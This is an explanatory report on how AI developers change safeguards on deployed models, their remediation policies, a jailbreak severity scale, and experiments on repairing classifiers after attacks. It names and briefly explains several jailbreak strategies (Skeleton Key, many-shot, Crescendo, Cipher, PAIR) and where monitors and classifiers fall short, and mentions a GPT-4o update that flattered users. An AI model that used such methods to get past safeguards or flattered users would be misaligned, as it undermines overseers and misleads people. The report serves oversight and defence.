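# How AI developers change the safeguards on deployed models, and how outsiders can check the changes

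## What changes in a deployed AI system, and why

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their large AI models to the public through chat applications like ChatGPT and Claude, and through programming interfaces (APIs) that other firms use to build products. In both cases, users interact with a deployed system, in which the company combines the model with written instructions, filters, tools, access rules, and software that picks which model answers. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training.

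A safeguard is any measure that makes an AI system less likely to cause or assist harm, such as training the model to refuse, filters, monitoring, or access rules. Developers continue to change safeguards after release. They tighten them when someone finds a way around them, and loosen them when they interfere with harmless work. Either kind of change is a safeguard update. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company retrained a filter on its Claude Fable 5 model so that far fewer ordinary health questions triggered it, but did not change the model's name.

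### One request on its way through

Developers can apply different safeguards to different accounts, so two people who ask the same model how a certain toxin acts on the body can get different treatment. The system has a record of the user's account before the model processes the question, and the developer can attach rules to that account. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a more conservative boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained this adjustable boundary into the model itself. Anthropic loosens safeguards for some organisations, which it vets by hand and then allows to use models without the real-time filters, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). A developer can change an account's status without training the model or changing its public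 name.

The company can also change the system prompt, a text that it places ahead of the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. Changing the prompt is a common stopgap because the company can rewrite it about as fast as any other document. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users, OpenAI first responded with a new system prompt, which went out overnight. The programmer Simon Willison published a comparison of the old and new wording. In its June 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that edits to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with some weaknesses, including in child safety, while fixes in training would wait for future releases. The system can also add instructions during a conversation. For example, Anthropic's *Building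 safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding text to the prompt to steer the reply when a user seems to be after spam or malware.

The question then goes to a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers for harmful content. Most of these classifiers produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system acts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available classifier, notes that a consumer chatbot and a regulated business may apply different thresholds to the same score. The developer also chooses what the system does above the threshold. It may refuse the request, send it to a less capable model (which developers call fallback), or let the model answer with a warning in its instructions. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) compared options like these and found that plain blocking made responses safer but noticeably cut the share of requests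 that got a real response. Cautionary instructions and rewriting harmful output afterward did better overall.

More fundamental changes to a classifier take longer. If the rules are in a configuration file, as in the design that *SAFESHIELD* (2026) proposes for small models, the operator can revise them without retraining the underlying model. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers against a new attack in 1 to 10 days, but that an attack exposing a more basic weakness might require new defences that take weeks to months. The biology update took "several weeks", during which staff rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, asked experts for comment, produced new training data, and retrained and tested the classifier.

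If the request passes, the model answers, and the safeguard at this stage is the model's training to refuse certain requests. This is usually the slowest part to improve, because it requires more training and a new round of tests. Returning to an earlier version is much quicker. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The withdrawal was complete for free users by the next day, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). ChatGPT users saw the name GPT-4o throughout. Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) noted that the ChatGPT version had by then had five major updates since launch.

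A second classifier checks the model's answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it. Checking everything twice takes a lot of computation, so developers have begun to use probes, which are very simple classifiers that work on the model's internal activity instead of its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls classifiers on input and output standard for frontier models and presents probes as an alternative that needs less computation. In the production system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The developer can also change the threshold for passing an exchange on. Updating the model can force a developer to update its safeguards too, because probes generally need retraining whenever the model changes, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry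 body of AI developers. The Forum adds that this retraining can be quick.

After the user has an answer, offline monitoring can check the stored conversation with slower, more powerful classifiers, because nobody is waiting for the result. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude write a short safety assessment after its responses across much of its traffic. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* (2026) gives the company's figures for Fable 5. The method catches 78% of the conversations that a classifier that costs more to run flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessment doesn't block anything itself, but staff may follow up by warning the user or closing the account. A developer could double or halve this monitoring without changing any answer, so outsiders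 can't detect the change by testing the system.

### Model, system and surface

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such changes into three layers, a division that is useful well beyond that study. Changes at the model layer alter the weights, for example through further training or through quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. The system layer covers prompts, classifiers, tools, routing between models and the amount of computation each answer gets. The surface layer covers differences between the chat application and the API, and switches from one model to another mid-session. Of the stages a request passes through, only refusal training belongs to the model layer.

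A repair on one surface, such as the claude.ai app, may not reach another, such as the API. Edits to the claude.ai system prompt protect only people who use claude.ai, because businesses that call the same model through the API write their own prompts. With Astra, the two surfaces differ by design. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task as possibly unauthorised, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but over the API the task stops.

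A model's name identifies only the model layer at best. API customers can usually request either a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, or an alias, a stable name that can point to different snapshots over time. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* (2025), an older version of its documentation, told customers that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of release. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. For its newer models, Anthropic promises that each model ID maps to one snapshot and that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". This assurance is meaningful but evidently narrower than it sounds, since the biology classifier on Fable 5 changed without a change to the model's name. The model named in a request also isn't always the one that does the work. Anthropic's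 *Made with Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that when the company ran benchmarks for the successor model with its safeguards switched on, Claude Opus 4.8 completed most of the cybersecurity tasks on which those safeguards intervened, and Claude Opus 5 the biology tasks.

A silent update is a change that materially affects users' experience of the system and that the developer does not publicly disclose with a named version and date. The August biology change was not silent, because Anthropic announced it. Smaller adjustments are harder to classify. In June 2026, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model, but shortly afterwards the same question got a normal reply (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Anthropic may have changed a threshold or a rule in between. The writer asked only once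 each time, so the difference could also be due to chance.

### Why developers make changes

New attacks are the best-known reason for changing safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic's 2025 report focuses on universal jailbreaks because, in its analysis, someone using a model to help build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of little use.

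The system also changes, and new abilities bring new ways to misuse it. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic concluded that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws with little human guidance, so it delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

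Other faults appear only when the system is in use. Some misuse looks innocent when each message is read alone, so Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns across an account, such as an automated influence campaign. Its staff can then use what they learn from traffic to develop new safeguards.

Complaints about blocked harmless requests lead developers to loosen safeguards. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and said the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. When a company starts with a safeguard that is too broad, it plans to loosen it later, so a looser filter doesn't prove that the company has stopped caring about the risk.

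The law can also require developers to make changes. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for documentation, transparency and monitoring after release, and a developer may have to change the system, or at least its records, to meet them. Abraham and Bucknall observe that such rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining those terms.

### What a threshold costs

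A safeguard can make two kinds of error: blocking a harmless request (a false positive) or missing a harmful one (a false negative). Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed (false negatives) | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
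| Harmful share of everything blocked | 0.9% | 14% | 16% |

The strict setting blocks only about 1% of harmless requests, but harmful requests are so rare that more than 99 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless. Moving to the loose threshold wrongly blocks 9,500 fewer people a day but lets through 15 more harmful requests. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what those 15 requests could lead to, and the answer may be different for a weapons question than for a rude joke.

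In the last column, the developer has instead retrained the classifier to tell the two groups apart better, without adding misses. An outsider who sends only harmless questions before and after the update can't distinguish this improvement from a loosened safeguard, because blocks fall from 10,000 to 500 in both cases. Telling them apart requires harmful test requests, and a fair number of them. With twenty, the tester should expect one miss if the classifier improved and four if the safeguard was loosened, and chance can obscure a difference that small. Anthropic reported that its August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It gave no matching figure for harmful requests, saying only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

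Published figures for real systems show the same trade-off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on its method, reports that the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. The 2026 production system refuses 0.05% of traffic, but that figure includes justified refusals, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Testers found serious weaknesses in the production system at a rate about two fifths lower than in an earlier design in the same paper, while refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. The added computation also fell, from 27.8% of what the model itself uses to 3.5%. Better engineering can improve several measures at once, but some of the trade-off remains. In June 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

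### Policies are not safeguards

The safeguards are governed by company documents. A usage policy sets out what customers may do. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which protections the company must have before it releases a model of a given capability. The classifier helps meet the framework's requirements, but the company can change either one without changing the other.

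In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without first defining its next level of protections, despite a 2023 promise to do so. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy had superseded the promise. The policy's main version history did not plainly flag the removal, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it. Removing the promise did not immediately make any filter weaker or stronger. The policy's third version, in 2026, adds a roadmap for safety work that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes as "fully subject to change" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

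Policy still affects repairs, because it determines what counts as a fault. Anthropic's framework required protection "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which the company interpreted as a duty to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, not to stop every attack. Under a narrower interpretation, some problems would no longer count as faults, even though nobody had fixed them.

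### The question for an outsider

Continuous remediation means continually finding faults in safeguards, fixing them, retesting the fixes and recording the results. Developers say they do this. OpenAI describes regression tests, which repeat old jailbreaks to make sure they still fail, and a rapid-response team that works around the clock. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had "effective remediations available" for every potentially effective jailbreak its testers had found, which does not necessarily mean it had deployed them all.

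To be convinced that faults keep being found and fixed, an outsider without access to the company's records would need to connect a particular fault to a particular change, see that the change held up against the original attack and variants of it, and know that users now get the repaired version. A change in the system's answers isn't enough evidence, because the cause could be a moved threshold, a different model behind the same name, or a new system prompt on one surface only. The outsider would also need to see the same process repeated with the next fault, since one announced repair doesn't show that the practice is sustained.

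## Developers' written procedures for deciding on a safeguard change

Written procedures are the easiest evidence of remediation for outsiders to get, because the largest developers publish theirs. A published procedure can show whether the company has assigned the decision to someone, set a time limit and required a record. Outsiders can later hold the company to any of these commitments, though the procedure doesn't prove that anyone follows it.

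### A template from 2023

In 2023 most public work on AI risk dealt with testing before release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, asked what a developer should do when that testing misses something. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, and adapted their answer from a US government guide to handling computer security incidents. It has four stages:

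1. **Preparation.** The company works out how its model could cause serious harm, sets triggers for action, names the people who may decide, and arranges fallbacks for customers who depend on the model.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff collect data on how the model behaves and how people use it, look for anomalies, and pass serious cases to the decision-makers.
3. **Execution.** The company chooses a correction, applies it, and tells customers and the relevant authorities.
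4. **Recovery and follow-up.** Staff repair the model, restore service, review what went wrong, and use the lessons in the next round of preparation.

The corrections themselves come in five kinds, which a company can combine.

| Kind of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restricting users | Block certain accounts, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Limiting frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of applications |
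| Restricting capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account, stop customers from training the model further |
| Restricting uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, cut the model off from tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market, power it off or destroy it |

Most of these measures take something away from users without repairing the safeguard. That is reasonable in an emergency, and O'Brien and colleagues leave the repair to the last stage. But a company can then contain a fault long before fixing it, so a useful record needs the dates of both the containment and the repair.

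The paper illustrates the full procedure with an invented case. A company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour, which makes it practical for them to build agents that work unsupervised for long periods. Journalists then discover that an opposition group has used such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company's security operations centre, a team that watches for threats around the clock, sees the reports, and its manager takes them to the chief information security officer. Following its existing plan for this kind of misuse, the company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services, and informs customers and government agencies. Over the next several months, it identifies the people responsible and adds more tracking, then lifts the limit again.

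In a second hypothetical case, attackers find vulnerabilities in a model's filters faster than the company can patch them. The company considers keeping the model available only to trusted customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. Before restoring service, it retrains its detection systems and tests whether the vulnerabilities are gone, and it may ask outsiders to certify the result.

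These procedures work only if the developer controls access to the model. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can't restrict the copies that other people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues also worry about incentives, because a company will find it much harder to switch off a model that customers have built products on. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had built anything on either model yet.

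### From a signal to a confirmed fault

Parts of this template now appear in company policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve developers that have published policies for keeping the risks of their most capable models acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide the most detailed material on what happens after release.

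Developers begin a repair when they learn that something is wrong. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) still includes a non-binding plan from October 2024, under which the company could learn of a new jailbreak through either offline monitoring or a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report faults. For Fable 5, Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for security reports, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers more generally to monitoring after release, including information about incidents.

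Somebody then has to decide whether the signal describes a fault. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic has published a list that helps with this, because it sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as building ransomware. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The classifiers should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
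- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging or managing patches. Any block here is probably a false positive.

When a classifier lets a request through, that is a fault in the first two categories, usually acceptable in the third, and correct in the fourth. Some reports fall outside the list. For example, Anthropic doesn't treat it as a cybersecurity fault when a user gets Claude to reveal its system prompt, because the company publishes those prompts.

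One boundary on the list depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 find only the software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find. As those models improve, more requests should therefore move from blocked to allowed, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed. Anthropic also warns that it may revise the categories. Anyone judging a past decision therefore needs the version of the list that applied that day and some idea of what other models could do at the time.

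Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if the company finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The passage sets no deadline for either step.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A developer that has confirmed many faults in its safeguards has to decide which to fix first. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in 2026, it published an early draft of a rating system for this purpose, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It is developing the scale with industry partners. Anthropic's reason was that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the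 one below it.

A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes. Two describe what an attacker gains from it, and two describe how quickly it could become a problem in the real world.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score drops if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the good parts.
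- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or attack types on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have the recipe.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get the recipe. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

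Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak could be very useful to an experienced hacker but so difficult to use that only someone who knows language models well can get it to work.

The reviewer adds up the four scores and converts the sum into a level. There is one exception: if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise the calculated level is a floor. Anthropic may raise it but can't lower it. The company gives three examples of reasons to raise a level:

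- A particular output is dangerous enough to demand a response by itself, for example a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- No fix is available in the near term.
- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other faults that are still open.

Adding the scores needs some correction of this kind, because a low score on one axis can offset a high score on another. A jailbreak that gives one devastating result, but that few people could find or use, may have a modest total. The one-way rule also prevents a company from arguing down an awkward result, which is useful when developers grade reports about their own products. It doesn't prevent a reviewer from scoring the axes too low in the first place. Anthropic's explanation of the scale gives no response times for the levels, so an outsider who sees a CJS-4 rating can tell that a fault is urgent but not when to expect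 a repair.

Anthropic's examples include three hypothetical cases built around Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In each case, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to identify the flaw. Two cases are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw, so the jailbreak is rated as more severe than in the third. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

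This is sensible if the aim is to rank dangers, since an attacker gains little from a model that repeats what a free scanner already reports. But it also means that a company could truthfully downgrade an old report to informational while the jailbreak still worked. A rating can also rise when neither the model nor the technique has changed. For example, if someone leaks a technique that a reporter had kept confidential, its discoverability score goes up. An outsider who sees a rating therefore needs to know the date of the assessment and which tools the reviewer used for comparison.

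### Who chooses the fix, and who approves it

Of these documents, Anthropic's 2024 plan comes closest to setting out a sequence of repairs. Staff would begin work on a patch. If they couldn't put one in place immediately, they would adjust the model's prompt to reinforce its safety instructions and send cases that need judgment to human reviewers. They would then retrain the classifiers and test them against the newly discovered patterns and realistic situations. The company also planned to share information about threats with partners. Anthropic labelled the plan non-binding, so it describes only what the company intended to do.

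In OpenAI's approval process, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads a Safeguards Report. The report covers how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to harm, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI also promises to choose, for every safeguard, a measure of effectiveness and a threshold it must reach. An outsider who knew those thresholds could check a repaired safeguard against them, but the company reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes about safeguards.

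This procedure is mainly for launches. It applies again after release if the company changes the conditions of deployment so much that the existing report no longer reasonably fits. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. A small change to a classifier's threshold would probably not qualify, even though it affects many requests. The framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026, when it published a separate document on how its practices relate to Californian and European rules.

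When a Google DeepMind model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before the model is deployed externally. The company's framework doesn't identify that body further. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it affects deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with some oversight powers. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on how Anthropic's risks compare with those from other developers, the board and the trust must also approve it.

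OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set out when they would accept weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It has to conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind also considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it assesses risk, but its framework doesn't require it to announce when they change the result.

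| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Deadline for repairing a fault | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Main written record | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Safeguards Report, plus the group's decisions and reasons | Risk assessment, plus a safety case at the higher thresholds |

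### The speed requirement that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a written standard for how quickly it should find and fix breaches of its safeguards. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, listed seven criteria for the safeguards on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass harm. One criterion, "rapid remediation", required the company to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks and other breaches fast enough to keep the system as a whole from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy suggested patching quickly, reporting to law enforcement and keeping logs as possible methods.

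The standard did not set a time limit in days. The speed required depended on what an attacker could do in the meantime, which only the company could estimate. A neighbouring criterion on monitoring required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was staying within the accepted level of risk, and to define a process for regularly reviewing its performance. With both criteria in force, a reviewer inside the company could at least have asked for the evidence and compared it with what Anthropic had specified.

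Neither criterion is in the current version, 3.4. Anthropic published four smaller revisions between April and July 2026, but its descriptions of them don't mention removing the requirement, so the full rewrite that took effect on 24 February evidently removed it. The nearest replacement is a promise to maintain or improve existing protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, along with attack testing, bug bounties and threat intelligence to keep assessing the danger from jailbreaks. Anthropic may change the details as long as the protection gets no weaker.

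A small part of the speed requirement remains in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which mention measures for "quickly detecting and acting on" violations of usage policies. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but won't guarantee it. A company can also act on a violation without repairing the safeguard, by closing the attacker's account but leaving the weakness for others to exploit.

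After the deletion, an outsider who suspects that Anthropic is fixing a fault too slowly can no longer point to a criterion in the policy that the company has failed to meet. The deletion isn't evidence that Anthropic now fixes faults more slowly.

### Keeping the safety argument up to date

A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable in a particular use, with evidence for each claim. For misuse, the central claims might be that attackers can't reliably get past the safeguards, that monitoring catches those who do before they cause serious harm, and that the people with the most access are trustworthy. OpenAI lists similar claims as a possible basis for its Safeguards Reports.

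A new jailbreak undermines a specific claim in such an argument. Suppose a developer based its first claim on a test in which skilled attackers worked for 200 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and a month after release a user finds one in an afternoon. The test result no longer supports the claim. The developer can fix the classifier and rerun the test, or it can argue that monitoring would have caught the user anyway, which requires evidence about monitoring that it may not have collected. Until it does one or the other, the published argument overstates how safe the deployed system is.

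The argument can also go out of date even if the safeguards don't change. In its risk assessments, Google DeepMind may consider, among other things, improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment and the record of actual attempts at misuse. If a new tool makes the model more useful to an attacker, a failure rate that was acceptable at launch might no longer be acceptable.

Google's framework is the clearest of the three on how to respond to new information after release. The company prepares a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, a point at which the model could contribute to severe harm without further protection. After release, Google may update the safety case, the risk assessment or the safeguards based on what it learns from monitoring. It sends any "material" update of the safety case to its governance function, which may call for further changes.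 Google decides whether new information requires an update and whether the update is material. The framework sets no deadline for updates, even when someone has disproved part of a safety case.

Anthropic uses its periodic Risk Reports for similar work. When a report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes, including temporary lapses, generally in the next report. It must also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. This is better for outsiders than an internal record, but it's slow. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic changed a filter the day after a coverage date, that report could appear a month later without mentioning the change, and the next could follow six months after that.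 The public might wait about seven months to learn of the change, and even then only if the company considered it noteworthy.

### Can anyone measure compliance?

Outside reviewers have found that the frameworks describe structure more clearly than results. The blog review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but objects that the sections on safeguards mostly do not specify how confident the company must be that a safeguard works. The reviewer therefore considers it "not much of a commitment" in substance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also a review, welcomes several changes but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

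These criticisms apply especially to repairs. A company may comply fully with any of the three frameworks whether it takes three days or three months to fix a serious jailbreak. Anthropic now has a third party check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good.

The companies reply that fixed rules become outdated quickly, and they have some evidence. Anthropic's early policy required capability tests every three months. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late because its teams wanted to do the tests better. It lengthened the interval to six months, having found that the shorter one led staff to favour frequent testing over thorough testing. In the current policy, Anthropic calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic issued five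 versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page lists four versions since May 2024.

This is a good reason not to name particular filters in a policy, since a filter that works today may be useless against next year's attacks, but a much weaker reason to drop the rapid remediation requirement, which didn't specify a filter or a number of days. Anthropic had already rewritten its safeguard requirements in October 2024 to focus on outcomes so that it could adapt its methods.

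Another of Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite fits the deletion better. Earlier versions committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that this included pausing development if adequate protections weren't ready. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the world could become less safe, so it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. That argument is weaker for repairs than for pauses, because a company can fix a known jailbreak promptly without leaving the market to its rivals.

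A rule about records also wouldn't go out of date as a rule about filters does. A developer could commit to logging the date it confirmed each serious fault, the date the repair reached users, and the result of the retest. Those entries would mean the same thing next year, even if attacks and defences had changed. None of the three frameworks commits its company to publish these records.

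## Experiments on repairing a safeguard after an attack

Researchers can test whether fast repair is possible without a company's records, by attacking a model, changing its safeguards and measuring how well the change holds. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed building a defence around such repairs, because no known safeguard stops every jailbreak. One of the strongest defences of the time had failed publicly within hours of its release. Under rapid response, a developer accepts that some attacks will succeed, watches for them, and uses the first few examples to block the whole class of attack. How quickly the developer notices and fixes a fault then matters more than how strong the filter was at launch.

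### Learning from one example

To see how much a defender can learn from a few attacks, Peng and colleagues built a test called RapidResponseBench. It uses three language models, each behind a safety classifier that reads the user's prompt. The attacks follow six published strategies:

- PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting a request
- ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside a different task
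- Skeleton Key, which tells the model to change its rules
- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour
- Crescendo, which approaches a forbidden topic over several turns
- Cipher, which encodes the request

A classifier trained on a single jailbreak might learn little beyond its wording. The researchers therefore gave each observed jailbreak to a language model, which summarised the strategy and applied it to other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 attempts per strategy and called the process jailbreak proliferation. Some attempts were unusable, such as one that was supposed to be about making a bomb but was instead about making an emergency warning device from household items.

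They then tried five ways of using the new examples, together with harmless prompts:

| Repair method | What the defender does | Result on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains the classifier further | Best of the five |
| Regex | Has a model write text patterns to block | Much weaker than on familiar attacks |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Much weaker than on familiar attacks |
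| Guard few-shot | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks | Held up better than regex or embedding |
| Defense prompt | Adds a safety reminder to the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on familiar attacks |

The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of new attempts that produced a harmful answer according to a judge model. To measure over-blocking, the researchers counted refusals of harmless queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. After fine-tuning the classifier, they reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged, so the improvement didn't come from blocking more. Refusals on the WildChat test rose only slightly. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifier may partly have adapted to that collection. A business with different traffic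 could see more false positives.

With one example of each attack strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks like those observed, and by more than 15 for altered versions. Of every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have succeeded before the repair, about 4 like those observed and 64 altered versions would still succeed.

The figures differ because the generated examples copied the form of the observed attack, and the altered versions changed that form. An attacker might, for example, switch to another code or hide the request in another kind of task. The classifier had learned something about the strategy, or it would have done far worse on the altered versions, but it had also learned features specific to the examples. The regex method lost so much of its advantage because text patterns depend even more on those features.

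Averaged over familiar and altered attacks, the attack success rate after guard fine-tuning fell from 12% with no generated examples to about 1.3% with all 1,000 generation attempts per strategy. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the examples lowered the success rate by only about 40%.

### One repair after another

RapidResponseBench trains the classifier on all the strategies at once, whereas a deployed system faces new attacks one at a time, and each repair could undo an earlier one. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a sequence of repairs with a small classifier that detects prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. The experiment used ten types of attack, with about 50 prompts of each for training and another 50 for testing. The classifier typically reached its best block rate after two training steps, although the slowest case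 took 38. We can't tell from these counts how many hours a company would need.

The researchers also compared retraining the whole classifier with a lighter method that trains a small set of added values. Both typically blocked every test attack. On ordinary prompts, the lighter method scored 85% and full retraining 80% on a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high.

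One classifier learned all ten attacks in turn and blocked every test prompt. But after each update, Yang and colleagues tested it only on the attack it had just learned, so this result doesn't show that it still recognised the earlier ones. The updates also contained only jailbreaks, so the classifier could have learned to block everything written in a certain code. It would still have had a perfect score, and the ordinary prompts would not have revealed the mistake because they were all in plain language.

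The best evidence on repeated repair comes from Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, who followed six rounds of retraining on a classifier in commercial use. Sangfor, the security company that sells it, employs some of the researchers. A round goes as follows:

1. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
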